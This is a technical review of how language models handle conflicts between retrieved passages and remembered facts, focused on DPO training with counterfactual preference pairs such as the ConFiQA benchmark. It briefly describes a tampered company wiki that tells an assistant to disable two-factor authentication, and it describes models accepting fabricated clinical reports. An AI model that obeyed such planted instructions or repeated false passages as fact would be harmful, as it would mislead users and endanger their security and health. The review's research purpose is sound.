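# Training language models to follow retrieved passages with counterfactual preference pairs

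## Retrieved passages, remembered answers and preference training

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions using retrieved documents as well as what it learned in training. When a question arrives, a search component called the retriever picks the most relevant passages from a document collection, and the system adds them to the model's input alongside the question. The main advantage is that a RAG system is easier to keep up to date. A language model stores many facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and some of those facts go out of date. Retraining a large model for every change is prohibitively expensive, as Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) point out in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, but replacing a document costs almost nothing.

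Retrieval only works if the model answers from the retrieved passage, and models often don't. One remedy is preference training on passages that researchers have altered to contradict what the model remembers. It is still unclear whether this teaches the model to use evidence well or to believe any passage it is given.

If a user asks in December 2021 who runs Twitter, a model whose training text ends in mid-2021 would answer "Jack Dorsey" without a retrieved passage. This is the model's remembered answer, which the literature calls "parametric" knowledge, after the model's parameters. If the retriever returns a news report that Parag Agrawal has replaced Dorsey as chief executive, the passage and the remembered answer disagree, which is called a knowledge conflict. A model that still replies "Jack Dorsey" has ignored the better information. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024)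 illustrates the problem with this same answer from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model.

The same question could be asked in 2020, when Dorsey was chief executive, with the retrieved article edited to name Satya Nadella instead. The model's memory would again conflict with the passage, but this time the remembered answer would be correct. Whether an answer counts as good therefore depends on whether it is judged by accuracy or by agreement with the passage.

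- *Context faithfulness* means answering as the supplied passage has it, whether or not the passage is true.
- *Factual accuracy* means answering as the world is, whatever the passage contains.
- *Abstention* means declining to answer because the passage does not contain the answer.

| Situation | Remembered answer | Faithful answer | Accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021, true report of the change | Dorsey | Agrawal | Agrawal |
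| 2020, edited passage with Nadella as chief executive | Dorsey | Nadella | Dorsey |
| 2020, passage about Twitter's offices only | Dorsey | None (abstain) | Dorsey |

Most experiments on knowledge conflict use the situation in the second row because the answer "Nadella" can only have come from the passage. However, a model that scores high on faithfulness in such a test also gives many false answers. Other tests cover the third row, such as PFaithBench, the benchmark in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026), which pairs a sufficient passage with an insufficient one for the same question. The model has to answer from the first and abstain on the second.

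### Why models ignore supplied text

Part of the explanation is that well-learned facts are hard to override. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model answered correctly from a genuine passage, swapped the answer in the passage for another name, and asked again. They summarised the result as a memorization ratio,

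$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the model gave the original answer and $p_s$ the share in which it gave the substitute. In T5, a family of Google models, the ratio climbed from under 15% to at least 50% between the 60-million-parameter version and the 11-billion-parameter one, on questions whose answers had appeared in training. Where the answers had not appeared in training, the ratio was far lower. Size still matters in newer models. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, put false statements to 18 models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and the larger ones tended to accept them less often.

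*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports an exception to this pattern. In one setting, evidence overrode rules that a model had seen often in training more easily than it overrode unfamiliar ones.

The training examples are the other part of the explanation. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained with poorer retrieval relied more on memory, presumably because their training passages often lacked the answer. Li and colleagues measured this effect more directly by fine-tuning PaLM 62B, another Google model, on question-answering data in which many passages did not support the expected answer. The model then followed altered passages 15% of the time. When fine-tuned on cleaner data instead, it followed them 52% of the time, although neither training set contained altered passages.

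Instruction tuning can have a similar effect. In this round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant by training it to imitate good answers to users' requests. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that this training strengthens the use of supplied text only at first, even though many of the requests come with a document or a table. They tuned three open models of about 7 billion parameters on general instruction datasets and, during training, tested them on inputs that contradicted what the models had already learned: altered biographies of 500 real people, invented world events, and instructions to finish a famous saying with the wrong word. For Llama2-7B, the share of answers that followed the input rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The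 peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the data, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause.

They tested some simpler explanations on Alpaca, one of the instruction datasets. About 5% of its examples mention countries or their capitals, but deleting these did not prevent the decline on altered passages about capitals. Keeping only the 30% or so of examples that come with an input text did not help either. The decline nearly stopped when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could most easily predict with the input text hidden.

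Goyal and colleagues explain this by the mix of training examples. Some can't be answered without the passage, such as ranking players from a table of scores. Others ask something the model already knows, such as which country Lionel Messi plays for, alongside an overview of his career. Early in training, the examples that need the passage produce the largest errors and dominate the updates, which push the model towards the passage. Once those errors have shrunk, most of the remaining improvement comes from examples the model can also answer from memory, and the updates push it back towards memory. Goyal and colleagues proved this two-phase pattern for a one-layer model under simplifying assumptions. For full-sized models, the filtering experiment is better evidence than the proof.

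Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, reached a related conclusion using a test that involves no conflict, in which a model must find one planted sentence in a long irrelevant text. Most of the eight open models they tested did worse after instruction tuning than their raw versions. When they removed the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, performance recovered and in some cases passed that of the raw model. So the models still had the ability, but the chat format was suppressing it. With the template in place, the models gave less attention to the user's text. By the researchers' measure, only 10% to 23% of the instructions in three popular datasets depended on supplied text.

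To fix this, they attached a special token to those instructions in training and to every test question afterwards. In one run on Llama-2-7B, this raised recall on the planted-sentence test from 0.34 to 0.70. A general chat score fell in three of the nine runs, including that one.

Both studies used models that are now old, and later work has qualified their findings. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared raw and instruction-tuned versions of three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Given a single false sentence ("Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball"), the raw Llama model followed it 67.5% of the time and the tuned one 26.3%, and the other two families showed similar drops. But when a short passage made the same claim with supporting detail, such as Messi being drafted into the NBA, the tuned models followed it 88% to 99% of the time,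 close to the rates for the raw models.

This result calls for some caution, because the longer version also repeats the false claim, and Goyal and colleagues had seen their decline on multi-sentence passages too. Still, retrieved passages are normally coherent prose, and there the resistance from instruction tuning seems to be weak. Pandere and colleagues also traced the behaviour to specific attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input matter for the next word. Largely the same heads were responsible before and after tuning, but their influence had increased or decreased. That suggests further training can shift the balance again.

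Instruction tuning need not weaken a model's use of passages if the training examples are chosen well. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models twice, once on examples with supporting documents and once without. The versions trained with documents scored 5.5 points higher on average across 11 question-answering datasets that supplied a passage, but did worse when they had no passage and had to rely on memory. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, also seems able to strengthen reliance on either evidence or prior belief. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, it moved decisions towards whichever was rewarded, provided the model tried the rewarded action often enough to succeed.

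### From altered names to altered training sets

Longpre and colleagues used altered passages first to identify a fault and then to correct it. Their method, entity substitution, used software to find questions whose answer was a named thing (a person, date, number, organisation or place) and replace every occurrence of that answer in the passage with another name or value. In one example, a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 is changed so that it declares war on Taiwan. The result is an edited passage, or "counterfactual context", in which a replaced fact supports a different, usually false, answer.

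Enlarging the training set by a quarter with such passages cut the memorization ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered questions also rose, by 7 points where the answers were new to the model and by 4 points on a separate news dataset. These accuracy gains are the best early argument for the method, because they show that the model also got better at reading true passages.

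The same paper contains an early sign that this training could cause problems, although Longpre and colleagues did not treat it as one. Before the training, the models had some protection against absurd passages. When a word or name replaced a number or date, they kept to the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. Longpre and colleagues remarked that this might make such models partly robust to misinformation, but did not report whether the protection survived the training.

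In 2022, Li and colleagues introduced knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), which aimed to make a model prioritize relevant passages over its memory, and its memory over irrelevant passages. A passage counted as relevant if it logically entailed an answer to the question. They mixed four kinds of training example. The target was the true answer when the model got a genuine relevant passage, and the false answer when it got a passage edited to support one. When the passage was irrelevant or there was none, the target was whatever the model had answered from memory before the training, right or wrong.

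In PaLM 540B, the largest model, this made answers follow edited passages 24 times as often as fine-tuning on the noisier data did, and made the model 6 times better at not extracting answers from irrelevant passages. The trained models had not memorized the false facts to any real extent, since without a passage they gave the false answers hardly more often than the untrained models did (0.7% against 0.6% for PaLM 540B).

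KAFT's only criterion for following a passage is relevance, though, so by design a false passage that clearly answers the question takes priority over a correct memory. Li and colleagues mentioned, as future work, ranking sources by trustworthiness, with some ranked below the model's own memory.

Goyal and colleagues later found that training on substituted passages can make a model worse at reading genuine ones. They added substituted passages to Alpaca, in an amount equal to 10% of the dataset. The model made better use of the passage on altered biographies, which resemble the added data, but not on altered sayings. Its accuracy on SQuAD, a reading test with genuine passages, dropped from 76% to 62%. They attribute the drop to the edited examples discouraging answers that agree with the facts, since the answers in genuine passages do agree with them. This contrasts with the gains Longpre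 and colleagues had reported, but the two groups used different models and data mixtures, so neither result settles how edited passages affect ordinary reading.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

All of these methods train by imitation, so the model sees the answer it should give and never the one it should avoid. A preference pair supplies both: one input with two answers, one marked preferred and the other rejected. The older way to learn from such pairs trains a separate reward model to score answers and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the main model's scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model itself. The formula is easiest to read in two steps. The first defines the gain $g(y)$ of an answer, the logarithm of how many times likelier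 the answer has become since preference training began:

$$g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The second is the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The symbols do the following work:

- $x$ is the input, here a passage and a question. $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one ("winner" and "loser"). $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
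- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$. The subscript $\theta$ stands for its weights, the only thing that changes.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training and usually the product of SFT. The fraction in $g(y)$ therefore measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability from its starting point.
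- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer has gained much more than the rejected one.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the reference model holds the new one back.

Rafailov and colleagues derived the formula from the older method's goal, which is to maximise reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. The best model for that goal has a known form, and solving it for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given input. That term cancels when two answers are compared, so the loss contains only the difference between their values of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

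The parameter $\beta$ controls how far training moves the model from its reference. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss with $\beta = 1$ falls to 0.22, leaving little to gain from this pair. With $\beta = 0.1$ it falls only to 0.63, so the updates keep pushing the model away from the reference. The updates also give more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks more wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make a model's output degenerate.

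The loss measures change relative to the reference model, so it can be low even when the preferred answer is still less likely than the rejected one. Suppose a model gives "Dorsey" a probability of 90% and "Agrawal" 1%. Lowering "Dorsey" to 45% and raising "Agrawal" to 2% reduces the loss by the same amount as above, but the model still answers "Dorsey". Overriding a firmly remembered fact therefore takes either a small $\beta$ or a lot of training.

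In 2024, Bi and colleagues applied this loss to edited passages, with the answer that follows the passage as $y_w$ and the stubborn answer, which relies on the model's memory, as $y_l$. The formula has no term for truth, so a model learns about truth only through which answer is preferred. In a one-sided pair set, where the preferred answer always follows the passage, the loss never penalizes the model for agreeing with a false passage.

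## What the model should do when passage and memory disagree

Before building preference pairs, developers must decide how the model should behave when a passage contradicts its memory. The choice depends on the system's purpose and on how often the retrieved passages are correct.

When a passage contains an answer to the question, both that answer and the remembered one can be right or wrong, which makes four cases. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) sorts its test questions in the same way. The last two columns of the table divide 1,000 hypothetical questions among these cases. Memory is right on 70% of the questions, and passages are right on either 90% or 60%. A passage is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the model knows the answer.

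| Case | Follow the passage | Keep to memory | Abstain | Questions (passages 90% right) | Questions (passages 60% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Correct | Correct | No answer | 630 | 420 |
| Only the passage right | Correct | Wrong | No answer | 270 | 180 |
| Only memory right | Wrong | Correct | No answer | 70 | 280 |
| Both wrong | Wrong | Wrong | No answer | 30 | 120 |

With the better passages, a model that always follows the passage answers 900 questions correctly, one that always relies on memory answers 700, and one that always picks the right source when there is one answers 970. With the worse passages, the same three models answer 600, 700 and 880 correctly. Abstaining helps only when both sources are wrong, because otherwise at least one of them has the right answer.

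Following and keeping to memory produce different scores only because of the questions on which exactly one source is right. If $p$ is the share of passages that are right and $m$ the share of remembered answers that are right, the advantage of following is

$$p(1-m) - m(1-p) = p - m$$

Following the passages beats relying on memory only when the passages are more accurate. This is true even if their mistakes are correlated, since a question that both sources get right adds the same amount to both scores. But the perfect chooser scores lower if passages and memory tend to fail on the same questions, perhaps because the model trained on the same web pages, since it then has fewer mistakes to repair.

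Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide a check on this rule in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*. They tested each question twice, once with a correct passage and once with an incorrect one, so the passages were right half the time. GPT-4o answered 70.8% of the questions correctly from memory but 53.9% with the passages. GPT-4o mini fell from 59.0% to 51.7%, while Llama-3-8B rose from 47.4% to 51.0%.

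Real passages are probably right more than half the time. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi et al., 2025), expert annotators read about nine top Google results for each of 458 queries. They found misinformation in only five cases and outdated information in another 62. The researchers chose queries likely to produce disagreement, so these counts are not estimates for web search in general.

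The arithmetic also assumes that the model reads its passages perfectly, which small models don't. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), retrieval lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 51.2 points on questions it could already answer and raised it by 8.0 points on the rest. The model could already answer 18.5% of the questions, so the net effect was a loss of 3.0 points. Even with perfect retrieval, it gained only 4.2 points overall.

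### Strict following

Under a strict-following specification, the model only has to be faithful to the passage, even when the passage is false. Bi and colleagues argue for this standard because a model's memory may be insufficient or out of date, and because users expect a model to meet their requirements. They add that specialised systems built around a closed body of documents need to adhere strictly to those documents. According to *HalluLens* (2025), the 2024 benchmark FaithEval applies the same standard.

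Following the passage has no downside when the question is about the document itself. If a shop's policy allows returns within 14 days, that is the right answer for its customers, even if the model remembers 30 days from other shops. The same goes for the notice period in a contract or the name of the king in a novel. In these cases $p$ is close to 100%, provided that the retriever has fetched the right version, so following the passage is the better choice however good the model's memory is.

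A news report on events after the model's training can be wrong, but the model's memory is almost certain to be worse. Even on older material, memory often disagrees with ordinary documents. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) compared the remembered answers of three open models with unedited documents. Depending on the model, the two conflicted on 39% to 54% of questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and on 78% to 82% in NewsQA, which asks about news articles. Both datasets treat the document's answer as correct, so these conflicts count as memory errors. Newer models remember more, so their figures would probably be lower.

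Another reason comes from legal work, where someone has to be able to check the answer against its source. The grading instructions in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tell the judge to use only the legal text shown to the model, not outside legal knowledge or assumptions about what the law should be.

A business running a system may also want it to keep to the business's own documents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Claude models should behave, tells Claude to follow restrictive instructions from businesses as long as there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them. An instruction to answer only from a product manual would presumably qualify.

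A model that strictly follows passages must also abstain when they lack the answer, which users may not like. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B with instructions to answer only from the supplied passages. The model was right 83.7% of the time from memory and 77.6% with genuine retrieved passages. Given true but irrelevant passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" from memory, but "Not enough information" when it had retrieved passages. The study is small, with 37 distinct questions about well-known subjects.

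The model was right to abstain by the strict standard, although a football fan would rather have the name of the team. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* even flags correct answers given without sufficient evidence, because the model may have relied on memory.

### Truth first

In open web search, the user usually wants the fact and doesn't care which page it came from. Huang and colleagues argue that a model should have "situated faithfulness" here, meaning that it gives the correct answer whether or not the passage is correct. It should rely on its memory when the memory is right or the passage is unreliable, and on the passage when its confidence is low or the evidence is convincing. Their goal is the perfect chooser from the arithmetic above.

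A model's score is the average of its accuracy with correct passages and its accuracy with incorrect ones. Accuracy with correct passages can reach 100%, but accuracy with incorrect ones can't exceed the model's accuracy from memory, because a wrong passage doesn't help with a question the model couldn't already answer. For GPT-4o, the highest possible average is therefore about 85%, far above the 53.9% it reached.

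A model cannot directly see whether a passage is correct, so it has to guess, and if it guesses poorly it does worse than a model with a fixed rule. In the example with 90%-accurate passages, exactly one source is right on 340 questions. A model that judges each conflict must pick correctly on more than 270 of these, or 79%, to beat one that always follows the passage. With 60%-accurate passages, the best fixed rule is to keep to memory, and the model must pick correctly on more than 280 of 460, or 61%, to beat it. So the more accurate the passages are, the better the model's judgement must be before doubting them improves its answers. Huang and colleagues went on to train a model to make this judgement.

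Besides its own confidence, a model can consider where the passage came from. Anthropic's document says Claude might reasonably trust the output of an established programming tool but should be sceptical of low-quality websites. The source matters most when the model has no useful memory to compare with the passage. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models change their estimates more for high-quality sources than for low-quality ones. Its questions are about statistics the models are unlikely to have seen, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973.

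Believing a false passage could do the most harm in medicine. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about clinical trials and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. Some altered reports described patients benefiting from heroin. The nine models they tested often answered that the effect was uncertain when they didn't have the reports, but mostly answered as if the treatment were genuine when they did. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, replacing the treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average.

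Mo and colleagues think models should usually keep to the supplied evidence but question improbable claims, as a healthcare provider would. They consider it unclear where to draw the line. Part of the difficulty is that their questions ask for a comparison "given these studies". A summary of the findings is a fair answer to that, however absurd the studies are, but it becomes dangerous when a patient reads it as advice.

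### Reporting the conflict to the user

A third option is to give both answers. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, argue that a model should not rely solely on either source. It should recognise the conflict, point to the part of the text where it occurs, and give a separate answer from each source, so that users can make an informed choice.

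OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, contains a similar example about instructions instead of facts. A user asks the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki page that someone has tampered with. The assistant is supposed to explain that some steps, such as disabling two-factor authentication, contradict normal practice, and to ask for confirmation before acting.

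When retrieved sources disagree, Cattan and colleagues recommend reporting the disagreement in full only in some situations. If the sources express conflicting opinions or research findings, the model should summarise the different views neutrally. If some sources are out of date, it should give priority to the newest information and may mention the older figures. It should disregard misinformation. Legal work may call for more reporting. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a legal model, includes a test in which the model must flag contradictions between documents and answer "unknown" when a needed detail is missing. The test uses 3,900 items from FaithEval, all from the parts on missing and inconsistent information and none from the part with edited false passages.

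Reporting every conflict would burden the user. In the example with 90%-accurate passages, the passage and the model's memory disagree on at least 340 of the 1,000 questions, and in 270 of those the passage is right and the memory is wrong. More than a third of the answers would come with a warning, and most of the warnings would cast doubt on a correct passage. A lawyer or doctor who can look up the point may accept that, but someone who asked a chatbot for a quick fact may have no way to tell which source is right.

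The model also has to notice the conflict. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 directly whether a text conflicted with its memory, it detected only 14% of the conflicts. Their best prompt, which had the model check the text sentence by sentence, raised this to 73%. With another prompt, GPT-3.5 correctly gave both the answer from the text and the answer from memory 57% of the time. GPT-3.5 is now old, so these figures mostly show that reporting a conflict is a separate skill.

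### Edited passages and correct memories

When a passage is edited to contradict a correct memory, only the memory is right. Bi and colleagues aimed for this case by choosing subjects from the most-visited Wikipedia pages, so that models would remember the facts well. They describe the answers that follow memory over the passage as "grounded in factual reality", so the rejected answer in each pair is the true one.

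This is also the only one of the four cases in which following the passage gives a worse result than relying on memory. If the aim were to answer truthfully, the pair's preferred and rejected answers would have to be swapped, so the pair makes sense only under a strict-following specification.

Counterfactual preference pairs can be defended indirectly. A model can't tell from a conflict alone which source is wrong, so a habit of following edited passages should carry over to questions where only the passage is right. Suppose a model's memory is right on 700 of 1,000 questions, and passages are equally accurate whether or not memory is right. If 90% of passages are accurate, switching from always keeping to memory to always following the passage would gain 270 correct answers and lose 70. If 60% are accurate, it would gain 180 and lose 280. The defence therefore depends on how accurate the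 passages are in deployment, which the pairs give no information about.

The right behavior also depends on what the user asks for. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) argue in *When Context Misleads* that a fixed rule fails because some users want an answer from a particular document or policy, while others want the truth and regard retrieved text only as evidence. They test both cases with the same questions and passages, changing only the instruction. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) also treats both aims as legitimate. It relies on memory when the passage may mislead and on the passage when memory may be out of date.

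Models do not fully meet either aim by default. *Task Matters* (2025) found that memory interfered when the task was to follow a conflicting passage, and that the passage interfered when the model was told to ignore it. Some methods switch between the two standards on instruction. But the inputs in Bi and colleagues' pairs contain only the passage and the question, with no instruction about when to follow the passage strictly. Training on these pairs therefore does not teach a model to treat a company handbook differently from an unreliable web page.

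## Building the edited passages and the answer pairs

Bi and colleagues took their pairs from ConFiQA (Context Faithfulness Question Answering), a benchmark they built for the same paper. Its passages resemble short encyclopedia entries but contain false facts, and each question has a faithful answer and a stubborn one.

### How ConFiQA turns facts into pairs

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Kyiv, continent, Europe). Bi and colleagues looked for subjects among the 1,000 most-visited Wikipedia pages, ranked by monthly views from 2016 to 2023, and kept the most popular ones using criteria such as the number of hyperlinks. They picked 41 relations by hand, including capital, spouse, employer and head of state. They allowed each subject only one object per relation, presumably so that every question would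 have one right answer. This left 30,295 triples covering 5,042 entities.

Triples can form a chain, because the object of one may be the subject of another. Bobby Moore, who captained England's footballers to the 1966 World Cup, was a citizen of the United Kingdom, and the United Kingdom's head of state is Charles III. Bi and colleagues extracted chains of two, three and four such steps, or "hops". To make a fact false, they replaced its object with another of the same type, such as a country with a country. They did this in three ways and made 6,000 items of each kind:

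- In the *QA* (question answering) set, each question depends on one false fact. Kyiv, for example, moves from Europe to South America.
- In the *MR* (multi-hop reasoning) set, they replaced one randomly chosen fact in a chain. The rest of the chain continues from the replacement and stays true. The Indian film *Gully Boy* becomes American, so the currency of its country of origin becomes the US dollar.
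- In the *MC* (multi-conflicts) set, they replaced every fact in the chain.

To make the passages, the researchers first had GPT-4 write a true description of each subject, about 100 words long, that mentioned the object. Software then replaced the object, along with its aliases and grammatical forms. They worked in this order because a model that writes directly from a false fact may leave the fact out or contradict it. For a chain of facts, they joined one description per fact. GPT-4 also wrote the questions, which name only the first subject, so that answering requires every step of the chain.

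The two answers come from templates. Each relation has a fixed sentence, such as "[subject] is a citizen of [target]", and each answer gives one sentence per fact, followed by the final object. The edited facts produce the preferred answer and the original facts produce the rejected one.

### The Bobby Moore item

The paper's main example comes from the MC set and has two hops. Slightly shortened, it looks like this:

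- *Passage:* Bobby Moore is an American former footballer, born in the United States in 1941, who helped "the American national team win the 1966 FIFA World Cup". The United States is a federal republic in North America, "led by President Željko Komšić".
- *Question:* Who is the head of state of the country where Bobby Moore holds citizenship?
- *Preferred answer:* Moore is a citizen of the United States. The head of state there is Željko Komšić. So the final answer is Željko Komšić.
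- *Rejected answer:* Moore is a citizen of the United Kingdom. The head of state there is Charles III. So the final answer is Charles III.

Komšić is a Bosnian politician, so the replacement is of the right type but from the wrong country. The preferred answer consists entirely of false statements and the rejected answer of true ones.

The matching templates help focus training on the words where the two answers differ. DPO compares the probabilities of whole answers, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive words. In the full templates, both answers begin "Bobby Moore is a citizen of United", so this part contributes equally to both and cancels out. The first words that affect the comparison are "States" and "Kingdom", where the model has to choose between the passage and its memory.

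But the loss cannot reject only the step that contradicts the passage, so it also lowers the probability of everything after that point in the rejected answer. That includes the sentence giving Charles III as the British head of state, even though the passage does not mention the United Kingdom. The *Gully Boy* item has the same problem, because its rejected answer includes the fact that India's currency is the rupee.

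The pair also leaves out a third possible answer, "Joe Biden", the head of state in the original Wikidata triple. A model would give this answer if it followed half of the passage, using Moore's new citizenship but relying on memory for American politics. Since the answer is neither preferred nor rejected, the loss does not act on it directly.

The printed example does not quite match the method Bi and colleagues describe. The true passage about Moore covers his time at West Ham and his tackling. The edited one adds a spell as a manager and his death in 1993. Replacing names could not have produced these additions, so at least some of the edited passages may be new text.

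### Which facts to change, and into what

A pair contains no conflict unless the model knew the original fact. Bi and colleagues relied on the popularity of their subjects to meet this condition. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested what each model knew. They asked it every question without a passage, dropped the questions it declined to answer, and had it write out the background to its answer. A second model, which judges whether one text supports another, confirmed that the background supported the answer. Then they asked the question again with this background as a passage. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, between 2.3% and 16.6% of the answers changed, depending on the model. They removed those questions too, since the model had evidently been unsure.

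Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, kept only the items on which a model still did not give the passage's answer after reading it. This left between 180 and 254 items for each of three models from one collection of false passages. A similar filter could be useful in training because the DPO loss starts out the same for every pair, whether or not the model already follows the passage. Without a filter, some of the training goes into pairs that need no correction.

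The next choice is how believable the replacement should be. Longpre and colleagues graded 80 to 100 edited passages of each kind by hand. A random answer of the same type from the same dataset fitted the sentence grammatically in 84% of passages. Names of the same type drawn from Wikidata by popularity fitted in 98%, the same rate as in unedited passages, while names of a different type fitted in only 16%. On questions like those in training, models gave the substituted name more often when the person was better known.

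A model may be even more likely to accept a replacement that is true in some other sense. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) compared random names with valid alternative answers as substitutes. On questions from SituatedQA, whose answers depend on time or place, the model gave the substitute more often when it was a valid alternative. On ambiguous questions from another dataset, the type of substitute made little difference, possibly because the alternative answers had a different form from the originals, such as "76th season" in place of a year.

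Believable replacements are better if training is meant to prepare a model for facts that have changed since it was trained. A new chief executive is plausible, while a Bosnian president of the United States is a sign that something is wrong with the document. Pairs built on implausible replacements reward the model for ignoring that sign. This is harmless when the model is meant to follow the passage strictly, but not when it will later read web pages of unknown quality.

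Developers also choose how many facts to change. Changing one fact and leaving the rest true, as in the MR set, produces a passage closer to a real document that contains an error. Changing every fact, as in the MC set, creates a harder conflict. Before any training, seven of the eight models that Bi and colleagues tested followed the passage less often in the MC set than in the MR set, although the chains in both sets had the same lengths.

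### Editing true passages or writing false ones

Replacing words in a true passage leaves clues to the original. Xie and colleagues replaced "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence about the capital of the USA that also mentioned the Washington Monument. Asked for the capital, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", and they suggest that the rest of the sentence pointed too strongly to that answer. When they had ChatGPT write a supporting passage for the false answer from scratch, models followed it readily. If they are right, models in earlier experiments sometimes had good reason not to follow the edited passages, because the text was incoherent.

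In that example, a model that still answers "Washington D.C." may be reading the passage quite well. If a pair built by word replacement marks that answer as rejected, training discourages the model from weighing contradictory evidence within the passage.

Getting a model to write false passages seems manageable, although Bi and colleagues worried that it would resist. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o invent a false answer and then a reference text to support it, and used a fresh GPT-4o chat to check that the two fitted together. They discarded cases where the model refused to invent an answer or got the format wrong. The resulting 29,000 examples cost $77.83, or about a quarter of a cent each.

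Passages written from scratch can be false throughout. In one such dataset used by Ho and colleagues, Paris lies "in the heart of Asia" and offers a mix of Asian traditions. These passages are consistent but unlike most real documents. The other dataset starts from real web text and changes only the first mention of the answer, so its passages are realistic but contradict themselves. In one, the opening sentence is about "autonomic" motor neurons, but the three kinds that follow (alpha, beta and gamma) are all somatic. Ho and colleagues also had to remove passages that never stated the false fact or that debunked it.

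A possible compromise is to let a language model do the editing. *COFFEQA* (2026) prompts a model for the smallest change that makes the passage clearly support the new answer, including changes to words that depend grammatically on the old answer. This should catch a "he" that needs to become "she", which plain string replacement misses.

Bi and colleagues' software did handle aliases, but the published examples show it replacing both too much and too little:

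- In the *Gully Boy* passage, "Set in the streets of Mumbai" has become "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai". The likely cause is that the software treated "in" as India's country code, IN.
- The passage on the film score of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* names Dan Romer as the composer in place of John Williams, but later sentences still praise "Williams' music".
- Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen has co-founded "United Nations Corporation".

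### Where the rejected answer comes from

In DPO, the rejected answer can matter more than the preferred one because the gain $g(y)$ is a logarithm. Raising an answer's probability from 50% to 100% adds only 0.69 to the gain. Lowering it from 50% to 0.5% subtracts 4.6, and the gain can keep falling without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected answer can therefore dominate the updates. Both answers may even become less likely, in which case the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair.

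Because ConFiQA's rejected answers are the true ones, much of the training's effect is to make true answers less likely when a passage contradicts them. Producing the rejected answers another way would change this.

One way to write the rejected answers is to fill templates with the true facts. These answers are easy to produce, and because both answers in a pair have the same form, length and style don't reveal which one is preferred. However, they don't much resemble what a model writes when it keeps to the true fact despite the passage. A real answer may dispute the passage, which the templates never mention. For example, before this training, Llama 3 8B was given a passage saying that Hikaru Nakamura wrote *The Silmarillion*, and it replied that the author was "J.R.R. Tolkien, not Hikaru Nakamura".

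The preferred answers are not in the model's own words either, which may have side effects. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of using DPO to teach a model to refuse unsafe requests. When the preferred answers were refusals written by people, the model refused too often and lost other abilities. Neither problem appeared when the model had written the refusals itself, prompted by a special instruction. The report attributes the difference to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model. Refusals are a different task, but a chat model also seems unlikely to write template sentences such as "The name of the current head of state in United States of America is".

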